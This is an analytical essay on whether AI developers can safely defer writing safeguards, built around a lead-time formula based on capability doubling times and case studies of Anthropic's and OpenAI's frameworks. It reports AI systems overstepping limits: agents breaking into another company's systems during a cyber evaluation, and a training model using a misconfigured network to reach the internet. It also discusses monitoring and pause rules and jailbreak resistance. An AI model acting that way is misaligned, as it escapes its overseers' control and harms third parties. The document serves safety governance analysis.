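xAI took 191 days to replace its draft framework and released Grok 4 in the meantime. A developer can estimate beforehand whether it risks ending up in the same position. It needs to know how long its models will take to get from a warning level to a dangerous one, and whether its staff can notice the warning and finish the missing work in that time.

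### The lead-time condition

A deferral works only if this condition holds:

D × log2(r) > m + s

The lead time is D × log2(r), where D is the time an ability takes to double and r is the threshold divided by the warning level. Suppose a developer starts work on its procedures when a model can complete 2-hour tasks, and the developer's threshold is 16-hour tasks. Then r is 8, so the ability has to double three times to reach the threshold. If it doubles every 100 days, the developer has 300 days to finish the procedures.

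The right side is the time the developer needs. Here m is the longest gap between measurements, and s is the time it takes to specify, build and test the safeguards. All of m counts because a model could pass the warning level the day after a measurement, and nobody would notice until the next one.

METR has published estimates of D for the time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. It measures length by how long the task takes a human expert, and most of its tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled every 196.5 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024.

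Later estimates fall between these two. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), uses METR's data for 80 per cent success rather than 50. It reports a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024, or 4 months (about 122 days) with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview included.

The table applies the condition to a developer that tests every six months, so m is 183 days. The two values of s, 120 days and one year, are assumptions.

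| Doubling time | r must exceed (s = 120 days) | Warning level for a 16-hour threshold (s = 120 days) | r must exceed (s = 365 days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 10.6 | 1.5 hours | 71 |
| 122 days | 5.6 | 2.9 hours | 22.5 |
| 196.5 days | 2.9 | 5.5 hours | 6.9 |

The required ratio rises steeply as the doubling time falls, so a modest error in the forecast can use up the whole margin. For example, in November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyberattack tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. With the same m and s of 120 days, a developer would have needed a ratio of 2.4 based on the November estimate, but 4.3 based on the February one. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially outperformed both trends.

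### Microsoft's autonomy scale as an example

Microsoft's autonomy scale suits this calculation because it describes the medium level as "a few hours" of human work and the high level as "multiple days". If medium means 4 hours and high means two working days, or 16 hours, then r is 4 and the ability has to double twice to go from medium to high.

Two doublings take 178 days at the fastest of the three rates, 244 at the middle rate and 393 at the slowest. At the fastest rate, Microsoft's best model could go from the bottom of the medium level to the high level between two six-monthly screens. Microsoft would have at least 61 days left after the warning at the middle rate, and at least 210 at the slowest. Only the slowest rate would guarantee enough time for 120 days of work.

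Microsoft could fix this by testing more often, without having to forecast anything. If the safeguards take 120 days, it would have to screen at least every 58 days at the fastest rate, or every 124 days at the middle rate. It would also have to allow time for the tests. A time-horizon evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

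The six-month gap is a worst case. Microsoft also screens each model during training and before release, so it would usually measure a new model sooner. But it doesn't specify how many times it screens during training, and a screen just before release leaves little time to build anything unless Microsoft delays the release.

A late warning at this point on the scale would also do limited harm, because Microsoft has already described its safeguards for the high level and would only have to install them. The gap between high and critical matters more, since Microsoft hasn't finished specifying its security for critical models. But Microsoft describes the critical level as full automation of AI research and gives no task length in hours, so nobody can calculate r for that gap.

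### How far to trust the doubling times

METR's time horizon is only a proxy for the dangers that developers track. A doubling time for programming tasks, like Magic's coding score, is weak evidence about biological weapons. Even among computer tasks, METR (2026) found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software, partly because models perceive screens poorly.

METR found similar exponential trends in AI ability across fields, but starting from different levels. If a dangerous ability follows the same pattern, a developer can plan around a doubling time of a few months, but it needs a separate warning level based on tests of that ability.

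The estimates have also become less reliable as models have improved. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with a confidence interval of 170 to 729 minutes. The suite had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of them. In March 2026, METR corrected a modelling mistake that had inflated the horizons of recent models, lowering them by up to 20 per cent (METR, 2026).

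METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite. Microsoft's high level is also assumed to start at 16 hours, so METR's test could show that a model had reached that level but not how far past it the model was. METR added the warning on 8 May 2026, the same day it added Claude Mythos Preview to its results. Only 140 days earlier, it had added Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of a little over five hours.

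Models may be further from the thresholds than these tests suggest. METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can check the answers, whereas much real work depends on context and other people. In November 2026 METR published longer, more open-ended tasks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) uses them to study abilities relevant to AI research. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which cites MIT Technology Review.

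Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares METR-based forecasts with OpenAI's data on tasks inside the company. It finds that the length of the real tasks OpenAI's models could complete 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. If he is right, a developer whose thresholds describe real work has more time to complete its framework than the forecasts suggest. But his evidence covers only a few months, and a cyberattack may be more like METR's tasks than like office work, because an attacker can usually check whether an attack worked.

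METR examined internal data at Anthropic from August to October 2026 and concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed around 80 per cent of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. It saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next twelve months, though it wasn't confident of that.

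Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to take much of this on trust. METR also used an index of benchmark scores, and doubling the pace on that index would not necessarily halve the doubling time of task length. If it did, a doubling time of 122 days would fall to 61, the required ratio would rise from 5.6 to about 31, and a developer that set its warning level from past growth would receive the warning far too late.

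Part of the acceleration appeared only in models that Anthropic had not yet released. Anthropic's published estimate was 1.7 times, and METR's figure on the same index rose to 1.9 times after METR added those models. Anyone who estimates D from public models alone may therefore be using an outdated rate.

### When ability arrives in jumps

The condition assumes that capability grows smoothly and is measured at least once between the warning level and the threshold. But capability can arrive in steps, and a step larger than r can skip the warning. Stelling and colleagues treat this unpredictability as a reason to build safety margins into thresholds and to specify safeguards in advance.

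New training runs are the most obvious cause of sudden jumps in capability. On METR's older set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 had a time horizon of 114 minutes, and its successor, Claude Opus 4.5, had one of 289 minutes, about 2.5 times as long. A jump of that size fits within the fourfold band that Microsoft assumes, but the developer might get only one measurement inside the band before the next model crosses the threshold.

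Capability can arrive before the procedures do even if the developer doesn't release a new model. AISI tested a later version of Claude Mythos Preview on its two simulated attacks against company networks. The model completed one that no model had solved before, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI concluded that later versions of the same model can meaningfully change its estimates. A result from early in training may therefore be a poor guide to the finished model.

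Better tools can also raise an existing model's scores. When METR moved its tests to a new software system, it compared results from the old and new systems on the same tasks. OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of 94 minutes with the old system and 78 with the new one. METR thought this was probably because of how the old system prompted the model and connected it to tools. The difference is small compared with the gain from a new training run, but it appeared without anyone trying to improve the model. A developer or customer who spent months working on the tools could presumably gain more.

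A developer that fine-tunes another company's model lacks the test history it needs to see a trend. If Microsoft had built only medium-rated models and then fine-tuned an outside model already at the high level, its earlier tests of its own models would have given no warning. The one-third cut-off in Microsoft's screening rule would also exempt a small amount of specialised training, unless frontier AI laws cover the model anyway. That training could be enough to add a dangerous skill to an already very capable model.

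When tests understate a model's ability, the developer believes it has more time to complete its safety framework than it does. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) per task in its main cyber tests. This keeps results comparable over time, but AISI acknowledges that the limit understates what the models can do. In its simulated network attacks, AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens and found that performance would probably still improve beyond that.

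The condition can account for this error. If a test makes a model look half as capable as it is, the effective value of r is half the intended one. Microsoft's ratio of 4 becomes 2, which is a single doubling. The lead time is then 89, 122 or 196.5 days. Even at the slowest rate, Microsoft would have less than two weeks to act after a six-month gap.

### How long the safeguards take

The time needed for safeguards is harder to estimate than the rate of growth, because developers rarely publish when they started and finished. The assumed 120 days might be more than a company needs for a filter it already uses elsewhere. It looks short for a new framework, given that xAI took 191 days and produced only a document with two numeric limits. If Microsoft took 191 days, it would have enough time within its assumed band only at the slowest growth rate, with 19 days to spare.

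Security against theft probably takes the longest to put in place. A company has to buy and install equipment, such as the tamper-resistant workstations that Microsoft expects to need for critical models, and change how its researchers work, whereas adding a new filter mainly means changing software. If the security work takes a year, a developer that tests every six months would have to start it when its models were between a seventh and a seventy-first as capable as the threshold requires, depending on the growth rate.

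Parts of the work can overlap. Staff can order secure hardware before deciding who may use it, and outside testers can start attacking one filter while engineers build the next. But a developer can do this only if it knows roughly what it will need. If it has promised only "appropriate safeguards", staff don't know what to order, so they have to specify the safeguards first, and all the time that takes is added to s.

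A developer that runs out of time can pause, and each day of pause adds a day of lead time, provided the pause covers everything that makes its models more capable. In the Microsoft example, if the work takes 120 days, the company would need to pause for 59 days at the middle rate and 125 at the fastest. Anthropic delayed the initial training of its new advanced models by six weeks in 2026, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). A delay of that length, 42 days, would be too short in either case.

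### Anthropic's fourth safety level

Anthropic and OpenAI had larger safety teams than most developers but still reached advanced levels before they had written everything those levels required. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sorts safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs). In the first version, from September 2023, Anthropic defined the levels up to ASL-3 and promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. This deferred commitment had a sensible trigger, since Anthropic would always have defined the level above its current one.

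Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, because it could not show that the model was far enough below one of the ASL-3 thresholds. By then its policy listed two kinds of ability that would require ASL-4: substantially helping a state's weapons programme and causing a "dramatic acceleration" in AI development. But Anthropic had not written the ASL-4 safeguards, and it said only that a future update would give more information.

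In 2025, people disagreed about whether this kept the 2023 promise. Anthropic had described the abilities that require the safety level but not the safeguards, so the answer depends on whether defining a level includes describing its safeguards.

The broader meaning fits the purpose of the promise better. Defining the next safety level in advance is useful because it gives engineers time to build what it requires, but they can't start from a list of dangerous abilities alone. The thresholds still had some value, because outsiders could now judge whether a model had crossed one.

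In November 2026, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra wrote that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold appeared to have been crossed already, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. She had read Anthropic's policy and METR's report on the company. This is one researcher's reading of "dramatic", which has no numerical definition, so a doubling of pace may or may not count.

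If she is right, Anthropic had up to eighteen months between its first ASL-3 release and the point when a model crossed a threshold that had required ASL-4 in 2025. Eighteen months is well over the 303 days in the worked example, so a company that started immediately probably had time to write the safeguards. Anthropic had also moved to version 3 of its policy in February 2026, so a model that crossed the threshold later that year was not necessarily subject to the 2025 rules.

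### OpenAI's Critical level

OpenAI described safeguards for the High level of its Preparedness Framework but not for Critical. It promised to stop developing a model that reached Critical until it had specified safeguards and security controls for that level. In 2026 OpenAI had to decide how to apply this strong default.

The company had handled an earlier step better. In June 2025, while its models were still approaching High capability in biology, OpenAI set out how it would strengthen safeguards, expand testing and add security controls. It also prepared for High capability in cybersecurity, and said it was planning as though each new model could reach that level. On 5 February 2026 it launched the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity.

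Six months later OpenAI was much less ready. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, dated 7 August, OpenAI (2026) reported concluding "last night", after tests over the previous few days, that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal.

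That announcement came 183 days after the High launch, the same as the gap between tests assumed in the worked example. A developer that tested only twice a year could have found High in one test and possibly Critical in the next. OpenAI noticed sooner because it was testing Astra during development.

By then OpenAI had already halted some work for another reason, after its agents broke into another company's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation in July. The table lists what OpenAI stopped and what it specified afterward, as the company described them in the August announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026).

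| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI halted or restarted | What it specified |
|---|---|---|
| After the July incident | Halted research runs that could execute code or reach the internet, then paused some frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks | Stronger isolation and monitoring for research systems |
| 7 August | Paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet new security controls | Isolated testing, restricted network access, better protection of weights, and monitoring of all Astra agents |
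| 18 August | Kept its largest planned training run and many other workloads on hold, while smaller runs continued | More detailed rules for isolation, monitoring and alignment, which it had started to implement |
| 28 August | Restarted the large training run | Security requirements for that run |
| 1 September | Still held back some smaller experimental runs | Safeguards for releasing Astra, which it now classed as Critical |

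OpenAI never stopped all development of Astra. It let training and evaluation continue if they met the new controls, and it gave safety research priority in the move to the more secure systems. The two-week pause was a response to the July incident rather than to a test result, although OpenAI later gave both as reasons for slowing down.

Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on when Astra reached Critical. On a literal reading, the duty to halt began when OpenAI determined that the model had reached that level. It announced this determination on 1 September, after it had specified safeguards and begun using them. But a model can have an ability before its developer confirms it. If Astra was already Critical on 7 August, OpenAI spent 25 days writing the safeguards while continuing part of the model's development. It restarted the large training run for future versions of Astra four days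 before it announced the classification.

OpenAI also specified the new controls mainly in blog posts. On 18 August it said it needed an approach that went beyond the existing framework, and that it would revise the framework to include the new safeguards. Readers of the framework therefore couldn't have known beforehand which safeguards would be enough for a Critical model.

Some of the new rules are specific. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system detects something worrying. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Outsiders with access to the logs could check whether staff had followed a rule like this. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing power used to run the monitored models.

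The standard for release is less clear, because OpenAI did not publish the score at which it would have refused to release Astra. It reported that the model refused 91.5 per cent of requests in tests of attempts to get round its cyber safeguards, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also uses filters, monitoring and limits on access, so the remaining 8.5 per cent wouldn't all succeed. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. OpenAI seems to have accepted that risk to release the model before it had refined the safeguards.

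OpenAI restarted the large training run 21 days after its first warning about Astra, much sooner than the assumed 120. It had a head start because it had strengthened its cyber safeguards with every launch since February and had begun securing its research systems after the July incident. But the work was incomplete. On 20 September, a model in training used a misconfigured part of the network to get limited internet access. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家.

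OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) set out a fuller set of rules on 18 November. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release. It also monitors all internal use that involves tools. These rules came 103 days after the August warning, closer to the assumed 120 days than the 21 that passed before OpenAI restarted the large run.

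InfoCom reports that OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, have since proposed that all developers prove they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a set level of capability. Under that rule, a developer would need to finish its safeguards before the model reached that level, which OpenAI did not manage to do with Astra.

The proposal would still need a measure that gives enough warning. OpenAI favours combining perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next part of a text, with other evaluations. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity scores are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A developer that relied too heavily on perplexity could see little change in the score even if a new reasoning method made its model capable enough to cross the threshold.

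## The arguments for and against leaving details until later

OpenAI wrote most of its controls for Critical models after it began to suspect that it had one. A defender of deferred commitments could reply that controls written in 2023, when OpenAI published its first framework, would hardly have covered groups of agents that break into other companies' systems.

The case for leaving details until later has four premises: rules written too early will be wrong, models well below a threshold don't need them, the developer will notice when a threshold is near, and it will then act. Critics answer that nobody can assess a safeguard that doesn't exist, that developers will end up writing the details when commercial pressure is greatest, and that some of their peers have already written more detailed frameworks.

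### "Rules written too early will be wrong"

Microsoft calls its framework "flexible and durable". In 2025 it expected to revise the framework significantly as AI and the science of managing AI's risks advanced, so it described general processes to which it could add better tests and safeguards as they matured. It gave the same rationale a year later.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky (2026) argues that a rigid commitment helps only if the developer has predicted the future well. A badly chosen one, he says, can take safety staff away from more important work, tempt people to meet its letter instead of its purpose, and turn colleagues against safety policies in general. Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023, wrote the Carnegie Endowment's report on if-then commitments, and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025.

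Karnofsky's evidence includes Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard, which led the company to concentrate on protecting model weights, especially by limiting how much data could leave its systems. He considers this a reasonable bet but worries that Anthropic neglected many small, dull improvements that would have protected it against more kinds of attack.

The same case also supports including more detail from the start. Some staff thought the standard required preventing even sophisticated technical employees with authorised access from stealing the weights. Others thought it required less, and Karnofsky believes Anthropic probably meets that lower standard even without the limits on data. Clearer wording could have settled the disagreement before the company did the work.

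Anthropic's work to prevent misuse is evidence against leaving details until later. The company defined its ASL-3 safety standard in September 2023, twenty months before it first applied the safeguards, and revised its policy more than once in between. To meet the standard, it built filters that block dangerous chemical and biological content. Karnofsky believes Anthropic's models would not have become so resistant to jailbreaks without something like the policy, although he is unsure whether the result justified all the effort.

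Anthropic (2026) says it intentionally left ASL-4 and higher levels "largely undefined" because it was difficult to specify the right safeguards for models several generations away. One objection is that a developer can commit to a result and leave the method open, as Californian agencies must when they defer environmental measures. But even the result can be hard to choose. According to Karnofsky, people generally understood the higher levels to require protection against state-backed attackers. RAND considers its highest security level, meant to stop the most capable of those attackers, "currently not possible". If Anthropic had promised that level of security, it couldn't have kept the promise alone.

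The risk that companies can't meet a standard is a weaker reason for leaving it unwritten than it seems. If no company can meet the standard that a dangerous model needs, governments would benefit from knowing that years in advance. The case for waiting is more convincing for methods, such as the design of a filter, than for the results those methods should achieve.

### "Weak models don't need the rules yet"

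Microsoft says its approach identifies highly capable models before the relevant risks emerge, "without imposing requirements on less capable models". This is sensible up to a point, since a model that can't follow a laboratory protocol has little need for safeguards against bioterrorism. A small company such as Magic might also never train a model near a threshold, and any time its staff spent on elaborate safeguards would then be wasted.

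However, a developer can write a rule long before applying it. Microsoft could publish a security standard for critical models today without changing how it handles its current models. Writing the standard would take staff time, but it would not slow or restrict the company's products.

The argument for leaving details until later also depends on a developer being able to tell when a model is well below a threshold. Anthropic describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology, where its models pass most of the quick tests. Anthropic can therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high. It supported an extensive laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous, especially because more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

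A developer can spend a long time unsure whether it needs the next level of safeguards. A safer rule would be to put off writing those safeguards only while simple tests still rule out the danger. METR's template for developers behind the frontier uses roughly this rule, whereas Amazon has no warning level below its thresholds.

### "The developer will notice in time"

Anthropic hoped to define its higher levels once it had "a better picture" of what more capable models would involve. Whether a developer gets such a picture early enough depends partly on the lead time.

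The developer also has to be willing to acknowledge that a model has reached a threshold. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* why this was a problem under Anthropic's old policy. Reaching a higher threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached it. Karnofsky, who observed this from inside the company, writes of "distortive pressures" on its risk assessments.

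Karnofsky also now thinks part of the premise was mistaken, namely that there would be a single line that companies would cross early enough to prevent significant risk but late enough for campaigns for worldwide action to have a realistic chance.

One response is to make the consequences of crossing a threshold less severe, so that evaluators can be candid. Another is to let independent evaluators decide whether a model has crossed it. They would face the same ambiguous results, but they wouldn't lose sales by reporting them. They would still need the developer's cooperation, and Stelling and colleagues found that none of the twelve developers had promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

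Anthropic acted on uncertain evidence in May 2025, when it applied its ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. More than nine months later, according to Karnofsky, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. But Anthropic had safeguards to apply. A developer without any would have to halt for an unknown length of time, so it would be more tempted to wait for better evidence.

### "The developer will then act"

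In his Carnegie report, Karnofsky proposed that developers delay deployment or development if they needed more time to put safeguards in place. He thought a company could still break this promise, but hoped it would work hard to avoid the embarrassment of missing a standard it had publicly associated with safety.

At Anthropic this worked fairly well for ASL-3. Making the models resist jailbreaks required teams across the company to build filters into products, keep them cheap and fast, respond to customers whose harmless requests the filters blocked, and make sure partners used the same filters. Karnofsky says the policy gave busy people with other priorities a shared goal.

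The urgency disappeared when Anthropic turned to ASL-4, whose goals Karnofsky describes as "daunting and abstract". Staff could try projects that were unlikely to succeed and would probably waste resources, or improve security gradually and hope that the requirements wouldn't apply soon. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would cross the ASL-4 thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to be ready by then without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting products so heavily that the effect would be similar.

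He blames the difficulty of the task, but the missing text may also have contributed. Engineers working towards ASL-3 had a detailed standard to meet, while those working towards ASL-4 had little more than a general idea of what it would involve.

In February 2026 Anthropic restructured its policy instead of filling in the missing levels. Anthropic says it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 in ways that made compliance easy, but this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. The policy now separates the safeguards Anthropic plans to adopt whatever its rivals do from a stricter set it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals and grades its own progress, but the goals are nonbinding. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July, keeps the industry recommendations and the roadmap.

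The main justification for the change was competition. According to GovAI's summary, Anthropic argued that if it slowed down to add safeguards and others did not, it would fall behind and less responsible developers could take the lead. Stelling and colleagues cite a similar argument from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, that fixed thresholds could disadvantage a developer whose competitors proceed with weaker safeguards. METR had anticipated the problem in 2023 and suggested that a developer might continue in some such cases, but only if it had exhausted other ways to prevent the danger and openly admitted that its work was no longer safe.

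Many critics saw the revision as a broken promise. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one reader recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Readers also objected that a company hasn't committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that Anthropic abandoned many commitments, including a promise not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous.

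Karnofsky replies that Anthropic always kept the right to revise the policy and that he always thought of the original as a first version. He accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause. His reply may answer the charge of bad faith, but it weakens the case for leaving details until later. If a developer can replace its policy as a threshold gets close, outsiders can't rely much on its promise to complete the policy at that point.

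Other developers besides Anthropic have also loosened their commitments. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published an index in which reviewers graded nine AI companies. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the reviewers said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause. These changes make it riskier to leave details until later, because they weaken the expectation that a developer will pause if its safeguards aren't ready in time.

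The table gives the grades from Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) that are most relevant here.

| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
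| Mistral | F | F | F |

The index doesn't cover Microsoft, Amazon, Magic, Naver, Cohere or G42. The grade for safety frameworks also combines four indicators, so readers can't tell how much leaving details until later lowered a company's grade.

OpenAI's partial pause on Astra is the best evidence that a developer will act, since the company could have kept testing until it was certain the model was Critical. But OpenAI decided for itself which work was safe enough to continue.

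### "Nobody can assess an unwritten safeguard"

Stelling and colleagues argue that one purpose of a framework is to let regulators, the public and the developer's own teams examine its plans before the danger arrives. For example, if a developer published a plan to limit the data leaving its network, an outside expert could point out that the limit wouldn't stop an employee from walking out with a hard drive. The expert couldn't identify such a flaw if the developer had promised only "appropriate safeguards".

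A defender can reply that an auditor can check what the developer actually does. Stelling and colleagues partly accept this and give credit for outside audits on some of their criteria. G42 promises an annual external audit, and Anthropic's 2025 policy provided for an outside review about once a year, expressly limited to procedures. But both check whether the company has followed its own framework, and a vague framework gives an auditor little to test.

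The risk reports that Anthropic introduced in 2026 are a better answer. Anthropic plans to publish one every three to six months, explaining how its models' abilities, the threats and the active safeguards relate to one another. In some circumstances, outside experts must review a version with few or no redactions and comment publicly. But when Anthropic announced the system, its models didn't yet require that review. The reports also assess safeguards already in use, so a flaw that a reader finds may be in the protection of a released model.

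### "Developers will write the rules under pressure"

It is easier to write a strict safeguard standard a few years before a model reaches a threshold, when nobody knows whether strictness will cost the company anything. Once a model reaches the threshold, the developer has already paid to train it, customers may be waiting for it, and everyone who helps to write the standard knows which model has to pass.

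Anthropic's revision is consistent with this argument, because the company gave up the strictest implied requirements when its leaders thought it might soon have to meet them. Anthropic says it restructured the policy before reaching the higher levels, and Karnofsky had been pushing for the change for about a year. This makes it less likely that Anthropic rewrote the policy to release a particular model, but the commercial cost of a long pause was already clear.

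Competitors' behaviour can add to the pressure. Stelling and colleagues found that several developers measure their own risk against that of others. Google DeepMind's latest framework lets the company consider how little risk it adds relative to competitors when deciding whether to deploy a model. Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed it to lower its required safeguards if another developer had similar capabilities without equivalent protection, provided that it acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the US government to regulate. If one developer lowers its standards, the baseline for the others falls too, and a developer that hasn't yet written its safeguards can adopt the lower baseline without breaking a promise.

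The best reply to the argument for writing rules early is that developers can still weaken them later. Anthropic and xAI have both done this, xAI by removing its numeric limits. Writing rules early might only shift the pressure to the people who revise them or to the evaluators who decide whether a model has crossed the threshold.

Revising a specific commitment leaves a record. Critics could describe Anthropic's retreat in detail because they could compare the old text with the new. A company that promised only "appropriate safeguards" can lower its standard for what counts as appropriate without revising the text.

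Karnofsky says he would have pushed for a "far less ambitious" first policy if he had expected people to treat any loosening as dishonourable. Critics may therefore be encouraging the vagueness they dislike. Karnofsky asks readers to judge each change on its merits. Critics could do this and still object to unexplained retreats, but they should then be at least as hard on a developer that never wrote a standard.

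### "Peers have already written more"

The best evidence for this criticism comes from Stelling and colleagues' study at SaferAI. They scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, which they adapted from older high-risk industries and grouped under four headings: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them with safeguards, and governance.

Each score is 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 per cent. A framework gets 0 if it doesn't mention the subject, 25 if it covers part of it with few details, and 100 if it meets the highest possible standard. Firm promises score higher than discretionary language. One researcher initially assessed the governance criteria and another assessed the rest. Two more then reviewed all the scores for consistency. The team published more than 100,000 words explaining its scores and suggesting improvements.

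The criteria have different weights within each heading, but the four headings count equally. Microsoft's scores of 7, 13, 28 and 25 per cent therefore average to 18 per cent.

| Developer | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
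| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
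| Best practice of all twelve | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

Stelling and colleagues calculated the bottom row by combining the highest scores that any developer achieved on each criterion. A developer that copied the best practice on every criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median. On safeguards alone, Microsoft could nearly double its score of 28 per cent and Amazon could more than double its 23 per cent. The gap is much larger for Cohere (12 per cent), Magic (8 per cent) and xAI (5 per cent).

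Some developers could fill gaps in their frameworks by adopting others' better practices. Google DeepMind recommends a particular RAND security level for each of its thresholds, which Microsoft has not done for critical models. OpenAI sets three aims for its safeguards against misuse: resisting jailbreaks, detecting harmful use and limiting access to people it has vetted. Amazon could state similar aims for models past its thresholds without waiting for new research.

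Defenders can point out that no developer has met the combined standard, and that a practice suited to one company may not suit another. Developers outside the leading five scored highest on 16 of the 65 criteria. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the leaders could learn from these companies, but also that companies with weaker models may find it easier to promise a lot because they face less pressure to follow through.

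The strength of the criticism also depends on what a developer has left unwritten. In governance, the best practices together score 75 per cent, but the median is only 20. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies have not adopted methods that have long existed in other industries, such as internal audits and risk committees. In analysis and evaluation, the best practices together score only 39 per cent, which may mean that nobody has invented adequate methods yet. Safeguards are mixed, with a highest score of 74 per cent for security, 40 per cent for measures against misuse and 30 per cent for measures against loss of control.

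Developers can reasonably put off publishing a numerical limit on loss of control because the science is immature, but that doesn't justify putting off the decision about who can stop a release.

### What the scores leave out

Stelling and colleagues score what companies have written, which may differ from what they do. Naver received 90 per cent for how often it evaluates its models, although quarterly evaluation was only a goal and its 2026 framework omits that goal. The study also predates the 2026 versions of Anthropic's and xAI's frameworks.

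A developer may get a low score because it deferred a subject, never considered it or described it vaguely. Stelling and colleagues didn't score deferral separately. A promise to do the work later can earn some credit. OpenAI and Anthropic each received 25 per cent for saying they intended to develop measures against loss of control, without detailing how.

The scores also involve judgement. No developer scored more than 10 per cent for setting a measurable standard for its misuse safeguards, although xAI's August 2025 framework arguably set one for biology and chemistry. xAI scored 50 per cent on halting development when safeguards fall short, based on a heavily hedged clause about shutting down a system. Magic scored at most 25 per cent, even though it promises to halt if its tests aren't ready. The criterion concerns safeguards rather than tests, which may explain the difference, but another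 scorer could reasonably have put Magic ahead.

Graders also rank the companies differently. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind, while the Future of Life Institute grades Google DeepMind's framework higher. AI Lab Watch, which considers a wider range of evidence, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent. SaferAI also helped to write G42's framework, which came third in Stelling and colleagues' ranking. They disclose this, but G42's score may not be independent evidence of what a smaller company can do.

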